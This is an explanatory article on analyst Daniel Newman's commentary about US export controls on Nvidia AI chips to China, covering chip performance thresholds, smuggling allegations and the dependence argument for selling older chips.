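# Daniel Newman on chip export controls, China and AI trade policy

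## Daniel Newman and the US controls on AI chips for China

Daniel Newman is a technology analyst in Austin, Texas, and chief executive of The Futurum Group, a research and advisory firm that works for many of the technology companies it writes about. Since at least 2023 he has commented on US limits on the sale of artificial intelligence chips to China. Most of the chips in dispute come from Nvidia, whose processors companies buy by the thousand to train and run large AI models. The United States has kept Nvidia's leading processors out of China since 2022 (Fortune, 2025) through export controls, which forbid certain sales abroad or require a government licence for them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these controls.

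Newman accepts some of this policy and disputes the rest. He says controlled chips reach China anyway. He would withhold the newest chips but sell China older ones, so that its developers stay dependent on American technology. He regards tariffs mainly as bargaining tools. He has said much of this on podcasts and business television, where the context of a remark can matter as much as its wording.

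### Futurum and its clients

Newman's Futurum Group biography says he contributes to Forbes and MarketWatch and has appeared on Bloomberg Television, the BBC and Yahoo Finance. He advises Fortune 100 chief executives, institutional investors and corporate boards, according to a biography he supplied to the Milken Institute, a think tank that runs conferences for investors and executives. He posts often on X and co-hosts a weekly podcast, The Six Five, with Patrick Moorhead, who runs another analyst firm, Moor Insights & Strategy. The two firms started the podcast as a joint venture in 2019 (Six Five Media, 2023).

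Futurum sells publicity as well as research, forecasts and advice. Futurum Group's *Content & Campaigns* offers technology vendors video, live events and marketing material for product launches. It describes Six Five Media, the company behind the podcast, as a producer of video "specifically crafted to elevate leading tech companies, their products, and their executives". In its 2023 announcement, Six Five Media named AMD, Intel and Nvidia among the companies whose events it would work with, and listed Nvidia's Jensen Huang and AMD's Lisa Su among past guests at its summit. A newer arm, Futurum Equities, publishes stock analysis for investors, which Futurum Group says will stay fully independent of the advisory business.

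Futurum Group's *Disclosures and Policies* lists Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Qualcomm, Broadcom, Micron and Samsung among the many companies for which the firm does or has done paid work. The list doesn't separate current clients from past ones, or show how much they pay or for what. The document also states that no employee holds shares in any company the firm's research cites. Under its terms, a client that orders a product benchmark from Signal65, Futurum's testing business, may keep a bad result private but may not publish a misleadingly edited one.

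Some Futurum articles end with a notice of these relationships. *TariffWatch 2025* (Smith, 2025) states that the firm works or has worked with many technology companies, "including those mentioned in this article". Newman's Futurum Group article *The U.S. Hints at Tighter Restrictions on China, but Not Without Pushback* has no such notice. He wrote it after executives from Intel, Qualcomm and Nvidia, all of which are on Futurum's list, had lobbied the secretary of state against tighter limits.

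Newman has a commercial interest in the subject. His firm has taken money from Nvidia and AMD, which gain revenue when Washington lets them sell to China, and he favours letting them sell some chips there. None of this shows that a client shaped his opinion, and he also wants the newest chips kept out of China, which would limit both clients' sales. Huang, by contrast, spent years criticising the controls.

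### The Flip

Statements from The Flip, a segment of The Six Five, need to be read with care because Moorhead and Newman take opposite sides of a question whether or not they believe what they are saying. Moorhead himself says they "pretend to debate". The segment was still running in May 2026, when the hosts argued over the importance of the AI company Anthropic, according to Podfriend's *The Six Five with Patrick Moorhead and Daniel Newman*.

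Newman's most relevant discussion of the controls is in Futurum Group's *The Fed, Inflation, and AI*, the transcript of a podcast from July 2025, just after Washington had agreed to let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales to China. Moorhead asks whether the restrictions on AI chips are enough or whether the United States should "open up the floodgates", and assigns Newman the second position. Newman argues forcefully that an open market would show where every chip goes, keep Chinese developers dependent on American products and slow down Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. After the debate, he rejects that position, saying that giving China access to all the technology is "a terrible idea" and that withholding the best chips and chipmaking tools is hobbling China's ability to compete. He adds that this part is only for people who listen to the whole podcast.

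Newman disavows the speech at its end, so a clip without the ending would reverse his view. He gives his actual view earlier in the episode, in the news segment, where he says that giving China three- and four-year-old technology is exactly how he would play it. Even there he teases that this may or may not be his opinion until The Flip is over. The disavowal settles the question well enough, since he can oppose selling China everything and still want to sell it some technology. An argument from The Flip is good evidence of Newman's thinking only if he also makes it outside the segment.

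### How the rules measure a chip

Whether a chip counts as "older" or "reduced" depends on what the rules measure. The first controls, in October 2022, applied to chips that both calculated fast and exchanged data fast with neighbouring chips. Nvidia slowed the H100's connection to other chips, left its computing power unchanged, and sold the slightly modified chip in China as the H800. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington policy institute that wants stricter controls, Chinese firms could buy the H800 for nearly seven months before the government restricted it too.

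In October 2023 BIS replaced the connection speed test with two measures. The first, total processing performance, is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A chip that does 100 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 1,600. Most AI chips process 8-bit numbers twice as fast, so their score is usually the same at either bit length. The second measure, performance density, is that score divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. It prevents a manufacturer from splitting a forbidden processor into several smaller ones, each under the limit, that the buyer could wire together.

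For chips meant for data centres, the October 2023 rule then sets two bands:

- The upper band takes in any chip that scores 4,800 or more, and any chip that scores 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92.
- The lower band takes in chips that score from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips that score 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Selling a chip in the upper band to China requires a licence. For a chip in the lower band, the seller can notify BIS in advance and may ship under an exception if the bureau does not object. The performance rule does not restrict sales of chips below both bands.

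### Why the H20 fell just below the limits

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit within what the US controls still allowed. The table compares its specifications with those of the H100 and the H200, a later chip of the same Hopper generation. The speeds are for ordinary 16-bit calculation.

| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second (trillions) | 148 | 989 | 989 |
| Total processing performance | 2,368 | 15,824 | 15,824 |
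| Silicon area (mm²) | 814 | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 2.9 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 80 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 3.35 | 4.8 |

The H20's score is 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 32 points, or about one percent, below the 2,400 at which the lower band begins. A chip also falls in that band if it has a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2, but the H20's density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9, about nine percent too low.

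The H100 has about 6.7 times the computing power of the H20 (15,824 ÷ 2,368). Larger ratios usually come from mixing two kinds of figure. Nvidia's headline number for the H100, 1,979 trillion operations per second, assumes "sparsity", a technique that skips zeros and doubles the count. Dividing that by the H20's 148 trillion, which doesn't assume sparsity, gives a ratio of more than thirteen. Arithmetic is usually the bottleneck in training, so each H20 is roughly 6.7 times slower than an H100 for that work.

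Running a finished model, called inference, is a different sort of work. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read through it about 57 times per second (4,000 ÷ 70) and an H100 about 48 times (3,350 ÷ 70). These are the upper limits on tokens per second for a single user, and the H20's is 19 percent higher. Computing speed barely matters here, because at about two operations per parameter, generating 57 tokens per second takes some 8 trillion operations per second, under three percent of what the H20 can do with 8-bit numbers.

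IFP's often-repeated figure, that the H20 is 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference, matches this ratio of bandwidths, but it doesn't hold for every load. A data centre serving many users at once can read each parameter once and use it for all of them, so additional users add arithmetic without adding parameter reads. On the numbers above, the H100 is faster somewhere past forty simultaneous users. Each user's conversation also takes up memory that the chip has to read, which raises that threshold. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast about national security law said the H20 is a weaker chip for training but still a very good one for running models.

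Neither BIS measure includes memory bandwidth. IFP proposed adding it as a third measure, or controlling every data-centre chip packaged with the high-bandwidth memory that BIS already restricts when it is sold separately.

The government restricted the H20 under a rule separate from the performance limits, which forbids the export of a wide range of chips for use in a Chinese "supercomputer". IFP calculated that a site would count as a supercomputer at about 2,700 H20s. Chinese companies had ordered 1.3 million, worth $16 billion, and would have had to spread them over some 500 data centres to stay legal. Moorhead told Six Five listeners that the H20 sat in the "green spot" where a seller needs no licence. He was right about the performance limits, but the supercomputer rule depends on what the buyer builds.

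### The rules from 2022 to late 2026

- October 2022: the Biden administration introduces the first controls on AI chips for China.
- October 2023: BIS replaces the connection-speed test with performance density, which catches the H800. Nvidia turns to the H20.
- April 2025: the Trump administration tells Nvidia that the H20 needs a licence, which stops sales. By IFP's account the government relied on the supercomputer rule, so the performance limits stayed where they were.
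- July 2025: Nvidia says it has assurances that licences will come, and AMD follows with a similar statement. Bloomberg Businessweek called it a dramatic reversal, since the administration had said the matter was not up for debate.
- August 2025: the price of the licences emerges. Nvidia and AMD are to pay the US government a fee, which ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* put at 15 percent; CNAS's *Selling H20 Chips to China Will Come at a Cost* (2025) asked whether the arrangement was even legal. Nvidia soon halts H20 production for China, the subject of CSIS's *U.S. Takes 10% Stake in Intel and Nvidia Halts H20 Production*.
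- December 2025: President Trump agrees to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, news that The Information's *Trump Allows NVIDIA H200 Sales in China, IBM $11B Confluent Deal* (2025) discussed on 9 December.

The last of these steps was by far the largest. The H200 scores 15,824 points, more than three times the October 2023 upper limit and nearly seven times the H20's score, and it has more memory bandwidth than the H20. In January 2026 BIS changed its policy to match, replacing a presumption that it would refuse such licences with case-by-case review. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), applicants must show that the sale takes no capacity away from US customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own users, and that an independent US laboratory has tested the chips. The government's share also grew. TSMC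 makes the H200 for Nvidia in Taiwan, and the chips incur a 25 percent US tariff when they pass through the United States on their way to China.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) released licence records on 19 November that normally stay confidential. Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved about 879,000, roughly a quarter. The usual approval was for 75,000 chips. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could each buy that many from Nvidia, and subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent could buy the same number from AMD. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reported that all four Chinese companies the committee singled out are on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed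 firms.

However, the records, dated 11 May, mark these transactions "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was about two percent of the $115.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. In its August forecast, Nvidia had assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China.

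On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped these shipments and had no current plans for more. She gave no reason, but a likely one is that Beijing has restricted H200 imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong that month awaiting Chinese permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

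Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that older Nvidia chips needed no further limits, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), but the administration was also tightening Chinese access to computing power in other countries. Tao and Chi (2026) covered that change for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, has agreed to testify about Nvidia's exports before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, according to Semblen's *Lutnick to testify publicly on Nvidia chip exports*.

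## Newman's claim that export controls leak

Long before Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, became a scandal in Washington, Newman was saying that controlled chips were reaching China. He said so on The Six Five at least four times in 2023 and 2024. Moorhead agreed with him in three of those episodes and didn't argue the opposite in the fourth, so Newman doesn't seem to have been arguing a side assigned to him for The Flip.

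### What he said in 2023 and 2024

Newman made the earliest of these statements in Futurum Group's *U.S. China Chip Controls*, from mid-2023, soon after China moved against the American memory-chip maker Micron. He says China still finds ways to bring in the most advanced technology, as countries have for generations. He also says China can't compete with the United States in AI without Nvidia's chips, and wants even the older ones because they are better than anything it can make itself.

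Newman explained his reasoning in October 2023, just after BIS restricted the H800. In Futurum Group's *US Bans China Export of More NVIDIA AI Cards*, he said that export controls "rarely work" unless the whole world cooperates, because goods can pass through several countries on the way to the buyer. He predicted a "merry-go-round" in which Washington keeps moving the limits and Chinese buyers keep turning to the grey market, where intermediaries resell controlled chips to customers who could not get a licence. Moorhead added that an H100 is about the size of a carton of cigarettes and has no function that reports back to Nvidia.

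Newman made this claim most bluntly in late July 2024, when Nvidia was rumoured to be planning the B20, a reduced version of its new Blackwell chip, for China. In Futurum Group's *Rumored NVIDIA B20 For China*, he says export controls aren't stopping the grey market: "Never have, never will." He adds that technology could probably track the chips, but he isn't sure people want them tracked. In Futurum Group's *Chip Makers Under Trump Administration*, from about 20 December 2024, he names Singapore, Vietnam and the Middle East as routes for chips into China, and jokes about Washington asking Nvidia to investigate itself.

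The claim that export controls rarely work is much stronger than the modest claim that determined Chinese buyers still get some controlled chips, and Newman undercuts the stronger claim himself. In the October 2023 episode, he also says that the United States "has a lot of say in how fast China can move in AI", which can be true only if withholding chips slows China down.

### Megaspeed and the criminal cases

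Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026) relays a CNN account of how Megaspeed went in three years from an inactive Chinese gaming subsidiary to one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) describes US scrutiny of the company's ties to China and reports that some of its Nvidia orders had turned up still boxed at a technology park in Malaysia.

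The Department of Justice (2026) published the official account on 17 November in a joint statement with the Commerce Department. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to it. That month Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he saw no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips to China (Droulers, 2025). In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company that month and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

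No court has found that Megaspeed sent chips to China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reported that prosecutors had charged neither Megaspeed nor Nvidia by 11 November 2026. The joint statement six days later announced no charges against either company. Singapore has been conducting its own inquiry since February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases. Its government says the inquiry into Alice Huang has nothing to do with espionage, according to *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026). Huang left the company in August 2025.

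The Justice Department says the Trump administration has charged seventeen people in six other smuggling investigations, though charges are not convictions. In the department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one FBI official alleges a conspiracy to sell "billions of dollars' worth of servers" to buyers in China, while another mentions hundreds of diverted servers. Even a thousand AI servers at $400,000 each would be worth only $400 million, so the two officials are probably not counting the same thing.

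Records also show that blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, according to Yang (2026) in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*.

### How many chips

The largest specific allegation is that a network linked to Alice Huang diverted about 240,000 restricted Nvidia chips, worth some $7.5 billion, into China. US officials made the allegation, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in *FT Ties Alice Huang to $7.5 Billion Nvidia Chip Smuggling Network* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal adds that no one has reported charges against her. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* reports that most of the chips were H100s and H200s.

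If all of them were, their total processing performance would be about 3.8 billion points (240,000 × 15,824), compared with 3.1 billion for the 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies had ordered before April 2025. One alleged smuggling network would then have supplied more raw computing power than all those orders for the permitted chip, with less than a fifth as many chips.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a much higher estimate for the whole trade. It estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million of them, or fewer Blackwell chips, which use more power. The estimate relies partly on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers,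 but the analysts also published evidence from customs statistics.

That evidence relies on Taiwan and China recording trade differently. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. If a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan. China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports exporting to China. The mismatch alone proves little, because the same customs category includes ordinary servers that need no licence.

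The prices are stronger evidence, because servers that reach China through Indonesia and Malaysia are worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far more than an ordinary server. Nanos and colleagues estimate this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 each, that is about 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips if each server holds eight. Some of it may be legal, because Nvidia sold licensed Hopper chips to China that year and the customs category doesn't separate licensed servers from smuggled ones. But SemiAnalysis believes the largest source is re-export from the United States.

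The table sets these figures beside the lawful trade. The first two rows may count some of the same chips.

| | Chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Network linked to Alice Huang | 240,000 | Allegation by US officials, via the Financial Times |
| Servers entering China through Southeast Asia, 2026 | about 220,000 | Conversion from SemiAnalysis's customs estimate |
| All restricted Nvidia chips in China | about 1 million | Conversion from SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts |
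| H20 orders before April 2025 | 1.3 million | IFP's figure for orders, not deliveries |
| Nvidia and AMD chips with a licence by May 2026 | 879,000 | US licence records; none had shipped by then |

There is much less evidence on price. Dividing $7.5 billion by 240,000 gives $31,250 per chip, about what an H100 costs an ordinary buyer, so the total probably reflects normal prices and not what Chinese customers paid. Smugglers presumably charge extra to cover intermediaries and the risk of seizure, but there is no reliable public figure for the mark-up. Smuggled chips also come without technical support, which gives them a relatively short working life, according to Webull's *Jensen Huang Slammed a $2.5 Billion Chip-Smuggling Scheme at Nvidia's Stockholder Meeting*. That would make each chip more expensive to use, though evidently not enough to deter buyers.

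### Renting chips outside China

A Chinese company can use chips without bringing them into China. It can rent time on Nvidia processors in a Malaysian data centre, send its data and software there over the internet and receive the finished model back. The chips stay in Malaysia, which did not need a US licence to receive them until November 2026. This offshore rental could therefore be lawful, and the quantities above are not meant to include it. Nanos and colleagues pointed out that Chinese companies can also lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

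US analysts expected tighter limits on such rentals in Southeast Asia, mainly in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Garekar (2026) wrote in *Data centres in S-E Asia could be the first to feel heat* that a clampdown would create a choke point for Chinese AI start-ups, which suggests that they rely heavily on rented chips.

Rental is a different problem from the one Newman described. His examples are of goods that pass from country to country until they reach China, which better policing could in principle prevent. Rentals were lawful, so Washington had to change the rule to stop them.

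### The interim rule of November 2026

It did so during a crisis at Nvidia. *Jensen out* (Fried, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive and left the board on 12 November. He had acknowledged an extramarital affair, reportedly with Alice Huang, whom US authorities also suspect of spying for Beijing, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). An export investigation begun in 2024 was suddenly front-page news. Treasury Secretary Bessent accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was moving Nvidia technology to China.

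Three days after the resignation, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. BIS stated in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. BIS normally writes these rules itself, so this was a public sign that it had lost control of the policy, at least for the moment.

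The rule took effect on 19 November. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, sets out the rule's two main requirements for the chip trade.

The first covers rental anywhere in the world. A seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. An H100 scores 15,824, so about 760 of them reach that threshold, while a large cluster for training AI models has tens of thousands. An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading the work over several sites, because the rule adds up the performance of data centres that share workloads. It also applies when someone buys chips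 for another purpose and later transfers them to this use.

Under the second requirement, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. No licence is needed if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the transaction.

Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS also makes claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier rentals. Morrison Foerster calls these claims contestable, so some operators who believed they were within the law may have to defend those rentals.

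Morales (2026) reports in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could now expose them to lawsuits. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia also told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. They add that customers in the region reportedly can't get the servers they had ordered from Dell and Supermicro, and that some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. Huang was back in charge of Nvidia by 4 December, but SemiAnalysis expected the new restrictions to outlast the scandal.

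Newman does not appear to have commented publicly on Megaspeed or the November rule, though he speaks on so many podcasts and broadcasts that a remark could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Whether leakage means failure

The events of 2025 and 2026 bear out Newman's modest claim and his image of a merry-go-round. Nvidia twice adapted its chips to new limits, while Chinese buyers smuggled in restricted chips or rented them abroad, and BIS has now restricted the rentals. But the chips China could legally buy got worse, from the H800 to the much slower H20, until President Trump agreed to sales of the H200, a policy choice that smuggling could not have forced on him.

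"Never will" is the weakest part of what Newman said. Moorhead's cigarette carton explains how someone could smuggle a single H100, but hundreds of thousands of chips travel mostly as servers worth hundreds of thousands of dollars each. Those servers come from a few manufacturers that all depend on Nvidia, and they leave a trail in customs statistics. If Nvidia and its partners really did halt deliveries to four countries within weeks, they could have done so earlier. Newman's aside in July 2024, that people may not want to track the chips, fits this better than his conclusion does. However, the halt is very recent, and buyers may find another route, as they have before.

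The best evidence that the controls have had an effect is that Chinese companies ordered the weakened H20 in bulk and rent better chips in other countries. They would have had little reason to do either if the grey market could supply all the H100s they wanted at a reasonable price. It can apparently supply many, perhaps a million by SemiAnalysis's estimate. A leak of that size seriously weakens the controls, but it still leaves Washington with some of the "say" over China's pace that Newman described in 2023.

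## Newman's case for selling China older Nvidia chips

Newman would sell China chips a few years behind Nvidia's best, but withhold the newest chips and the machines for making them. He arrived at this position between 2023 and 2025, and his reasons changed during that time.

### From guidelines to older chips

In his 2023 Futurum Group article, Newman said both sides had valid concerns but called the restrictions a misstep for American chipmakers, because China accounted for more than a third of world demand for semiconductors. He wanted "clear guidelines on what China can create" instead of a cut-off, and he didn't distinguish between older and newer chips. He thought China would get the chips it needed from someone whatever Washington did. He didn't explain who would enforce guidelines inside China, and he conceded that the idea might be naive.

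In July 2024, discussing the rumoured B20 chip, Newman urged Nvidia to win Chinese customers quickly and get them using CUDA, its programming software (Futurum Group). Companies that write their code for CUDA have to rewrite, test and tune it before they can use another maker's chips. Newman said Nvidia had almost 93 percent of the market for enterprise GPUs, the type of processor used for AI, and that nobody would leave unless Nvidia managed things badly. He treated national security as a separate matter, saying the controls were largely about defence and hacking, while Chinese banks, hospitals and manufacturers needed GPUs for ordinary business.

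By May 2025 Newman no longer thought China could easily get what it needed elsewhere. According to headlines, Huawei was about to ship a chip as good as the H100 in volume, yet he was also hearing that Nvidia planned an even weaker H20 for China. In the news segment of Futurum Group's *Tech Titans Under Scrutiny*, before The Flip began, he argued that these stories didn't make sense together. He reasoned that China puts itself first and would drop Nvidia as soon as it had an equal product, so its continued demand for weakened chips showed that it had none: "They need it because they need it." He thought China might one day manage without Nvidia, but not as soon as the headlines suggested.

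Two months later, when Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume, he endorsed selling China three- and four-year-old technology. He made the security argument most explicitly in a 2026 statement preserved in an automated news summary, *Futurum CEO Endorses Selling Older Nvidia AI GPUs to China for Security*. According to the summary, Newman said older GPUs would reduce China's incentive to develop its own advanced chips but wouldn't greatly improve its AI. The summary doesn't specify which chips he meant.

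### The July 2025 debate

In the Flip debate of July 2025, Moorhead assigned Newman the case for opening sales completely. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had a reputation for building strong models on very little hardware. Newman dismissed this and said it had used hundreds of millions, if not billions, of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, including some that Nvidia had not made for China (Futurum Group). He argued that Washington was too incompetent to stop the grey market, so it might as well let Nvidia take the revenue and see where the chips went. He also argued that with Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology and Huawei held back, China would have less need to build its own lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon.

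He also argued that American companies needed the pressure of knowing that Huawei could catch up at any time. This doesn't fit well with the rest of the speech, because if open sales hold Huawei back, they also make it less of a threat.

Moorhead, arguing for restrictions, would have sent China as many H20s or B20s as possible and limited only top chips such as Nvidia's Rubin. He wanted cloud companies to watch how customers used their chips. He said anyone running 50,000 GPUs at once is almost certainly training a leading AI model, and the operator can find out who it is. He called it a fantasy that the Chinese military would train models on Nvidia chips in Saudi Arabia or the United States. He also wanted penalties for operators such as G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, if the wrong people got access to computing power.

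At the end of his speech, Newman disavowed it and said protectionism gave the United States more time in the lead. He said China was hamstrung by the loss of the best GPUs, leading-edge manufacturing processes, and machines from ASML, the Dutch lithography company.

Moorhead's assigned side was therefore much closer to Newman's real position than Newman's own speech was. Two arguments from the speech match what he had already said elsewhere. In 2023 he wrote that he preferred a transparent technology market to one that grows in the shadows, and in 2024 he described Nvidia's hold on developers. Outside the debate, though, he uses the dependence argument to justify selling only older chips.

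### How selling chips would create dependence

Put together, Newman's statements describe a chain of four steps:

1. Washington lets Nvidia sell older chips, and Chinese companies buy them because they work better than Chinese ones.
2. Chinese developers keep writing for CUDA, so switching to Huawei's Ascend chips becomes more expensive every year.
3. Huawei loses customers. It has less revenue to spend on new chips and fewer developers finding faults in its software.
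4. American companies meanwhile use the newest chips, and China stays about a generation behind.

Counterpoint Research's *NVIDIA GPUs Fit into China AI Chip Self sufficiency Plan* similarly argued that selling China the H200 could slow the country's drive for self-sufficiency, but that the Blackwell B200 delivers nearly three times the H200's throughput.

Some evidence suggests that withholding chips has the opposite effect. CSIS's *Export Controls* concluded that the restrictions had led China to speed up its own chipmaking efforts. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, warned investors that the controls may be giving Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon an opening that subsidies never could. Neither source shows that renewed sales would undo the effect. A government that has lost its supply once has good reason to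 build its own industry even after sales resume.

Newman's argument about dependence is based on software and Huawei's sales. Another dependence argument concerns Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's chips. If China can't buy those chips, it may have less to lose by invading. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND and Chris Miller, author of *Chip War*, discussed this question on ChinaTalk in 2025.

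### Huawei against Nvidia

Newman is right that Huawei is behind. In July 2025 he said that Huawei could match Nvidia's performance by wiring together three or four times as many chips, but that its software was worse than CUDA and that even Chinese developers preferred Nvidia. Moorhead added that Huawei's CloudMatrix system makes up for weaker chips with direct optical links between them, and uses about three times the power.

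In December 2025, Nvidia's H200 still outperformed China's own AI chips even though it was already behind Nvidia's Blackwell generation, according to TrendForce's *China's CSPs and OEMs likely to Actively Procure H200* (2025). Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

However, Huawei's low output is a problem for the third step of Newman's argument. Nvidia can take revenue from Huawei only if Huawei would otherwise have sold more chips, and Huawei may already be selling all it can make. Jing Yang, Asia bureau chief at The Information, told Leong (2026) in *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* that DeepSeek and Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, can afford more computing power than they can get. With chips that scarce, an extra Nvidia processor probably adds to China's total supply and takes little revenue from Huawei.

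The argument is stronger for software. Developers who can't get enough Nvidia chips have to make Ascends work, and others then benefit from what they learn. DeepSeek has adapted models to run on Ascends, a step that more Nvidia chips might have delayed. Its work also weakens Newman's claim that developers "don't want to touch" Huawei's software, though running a finished model on new chips is generally easier than training one on them.

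Newman also compared Huawei with AMD, reasoning that if AMD struggles to win customers from Nvidia with a compelling product, Huawei must be much further from doing so. But Chinese companies, unlike AMD's customers, have to take instructions from Beijing.

Jensen Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from about 95 percent to zero, which Counterpoint attributed to US export rules. Nvidia had already done what Newman recommended in 2024, winning nearly the whole market and getting Chinese developers onto CUDA, but that didn't protect its sales once governments intervened.

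### The security objection

Critics of the sales worry more about what China could do with the chips now. Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington policy group, told ChinaTalk that President Trump's December 2025 decision to allow H200 sales was "a disaster". He also discussed its implications for the military balance.

Newman answered in 2024 that not every Chinese business belongs to the Communist Party. Moorhead went further in the July 2025 episode and said Huawei made enough Ascends for both military and civilian users. If so, the controls would mostly deprive civilians. But chips are partly interchangeable, so the more Nvidia processors civilian companies buy, the more Ascends are left for the military. Civilian buyers are also hard to separate from military ones when the Pentagon lists Alibaba and Tencent, both approved H200 buyers, as alleged military-backed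 firms.

"Older" is also a loose limit. When Newman endorsed selling three- and four-year-old technology, he was discussing the H20, which Nvidia had deliberately weakened. The H200 belongs to the same Hopper generation, introduced in 2022, but Nvidia did not weaken it. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing described the H200 as six times better than the best chip then available to China. The H200 has roughly six times the H20's computing power, so the speaker was apparently leaving out Huawei's chips and smuggled ones.

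A rule based on a chip's age also allows more powerful chips every year. By November 2026 Nvidia had shipped its first Vera Rubin systems, making Blackwell the previous generation. Blackwell dates from 2024, so it will be three years old in 2027, and Newman's rule of thumb would then seem to allow the chips that Trump refused to sell in 2025. The Institute for Progress objected even to the H20, because its fast memory made it good at running trained models. Critics who wanted that chip withheld are unlikely to accept Newman's rule.

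### What Newman expected China to buy

In July 2025 Newman said reopened sales might be worth $7.5 billion a quarter to Nvidia. This was plausible because Chinese companies had ordered 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion before the April restrictions, enough to cover two quarters at that rate. Those orders averaged about $12,300 a chip, so $7.5 billion a quarter meant some 610,000 chips. Huang was more optimistic and put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call.

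Newman's forecast was far too high. Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 Nvidia left the H20 out of its guidance but said it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth that quarter if geopolitical problems eased. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth, less than one percent of Newman's figure. VectorShift attributed the lack of large orders to geopolitics and growing competition in China. Newman's firm, Futurum Group, reported in *NVIDIA Q3 FY 2026* that Nvidia was assuming no data-centre computing revenue from China in the following quarter.

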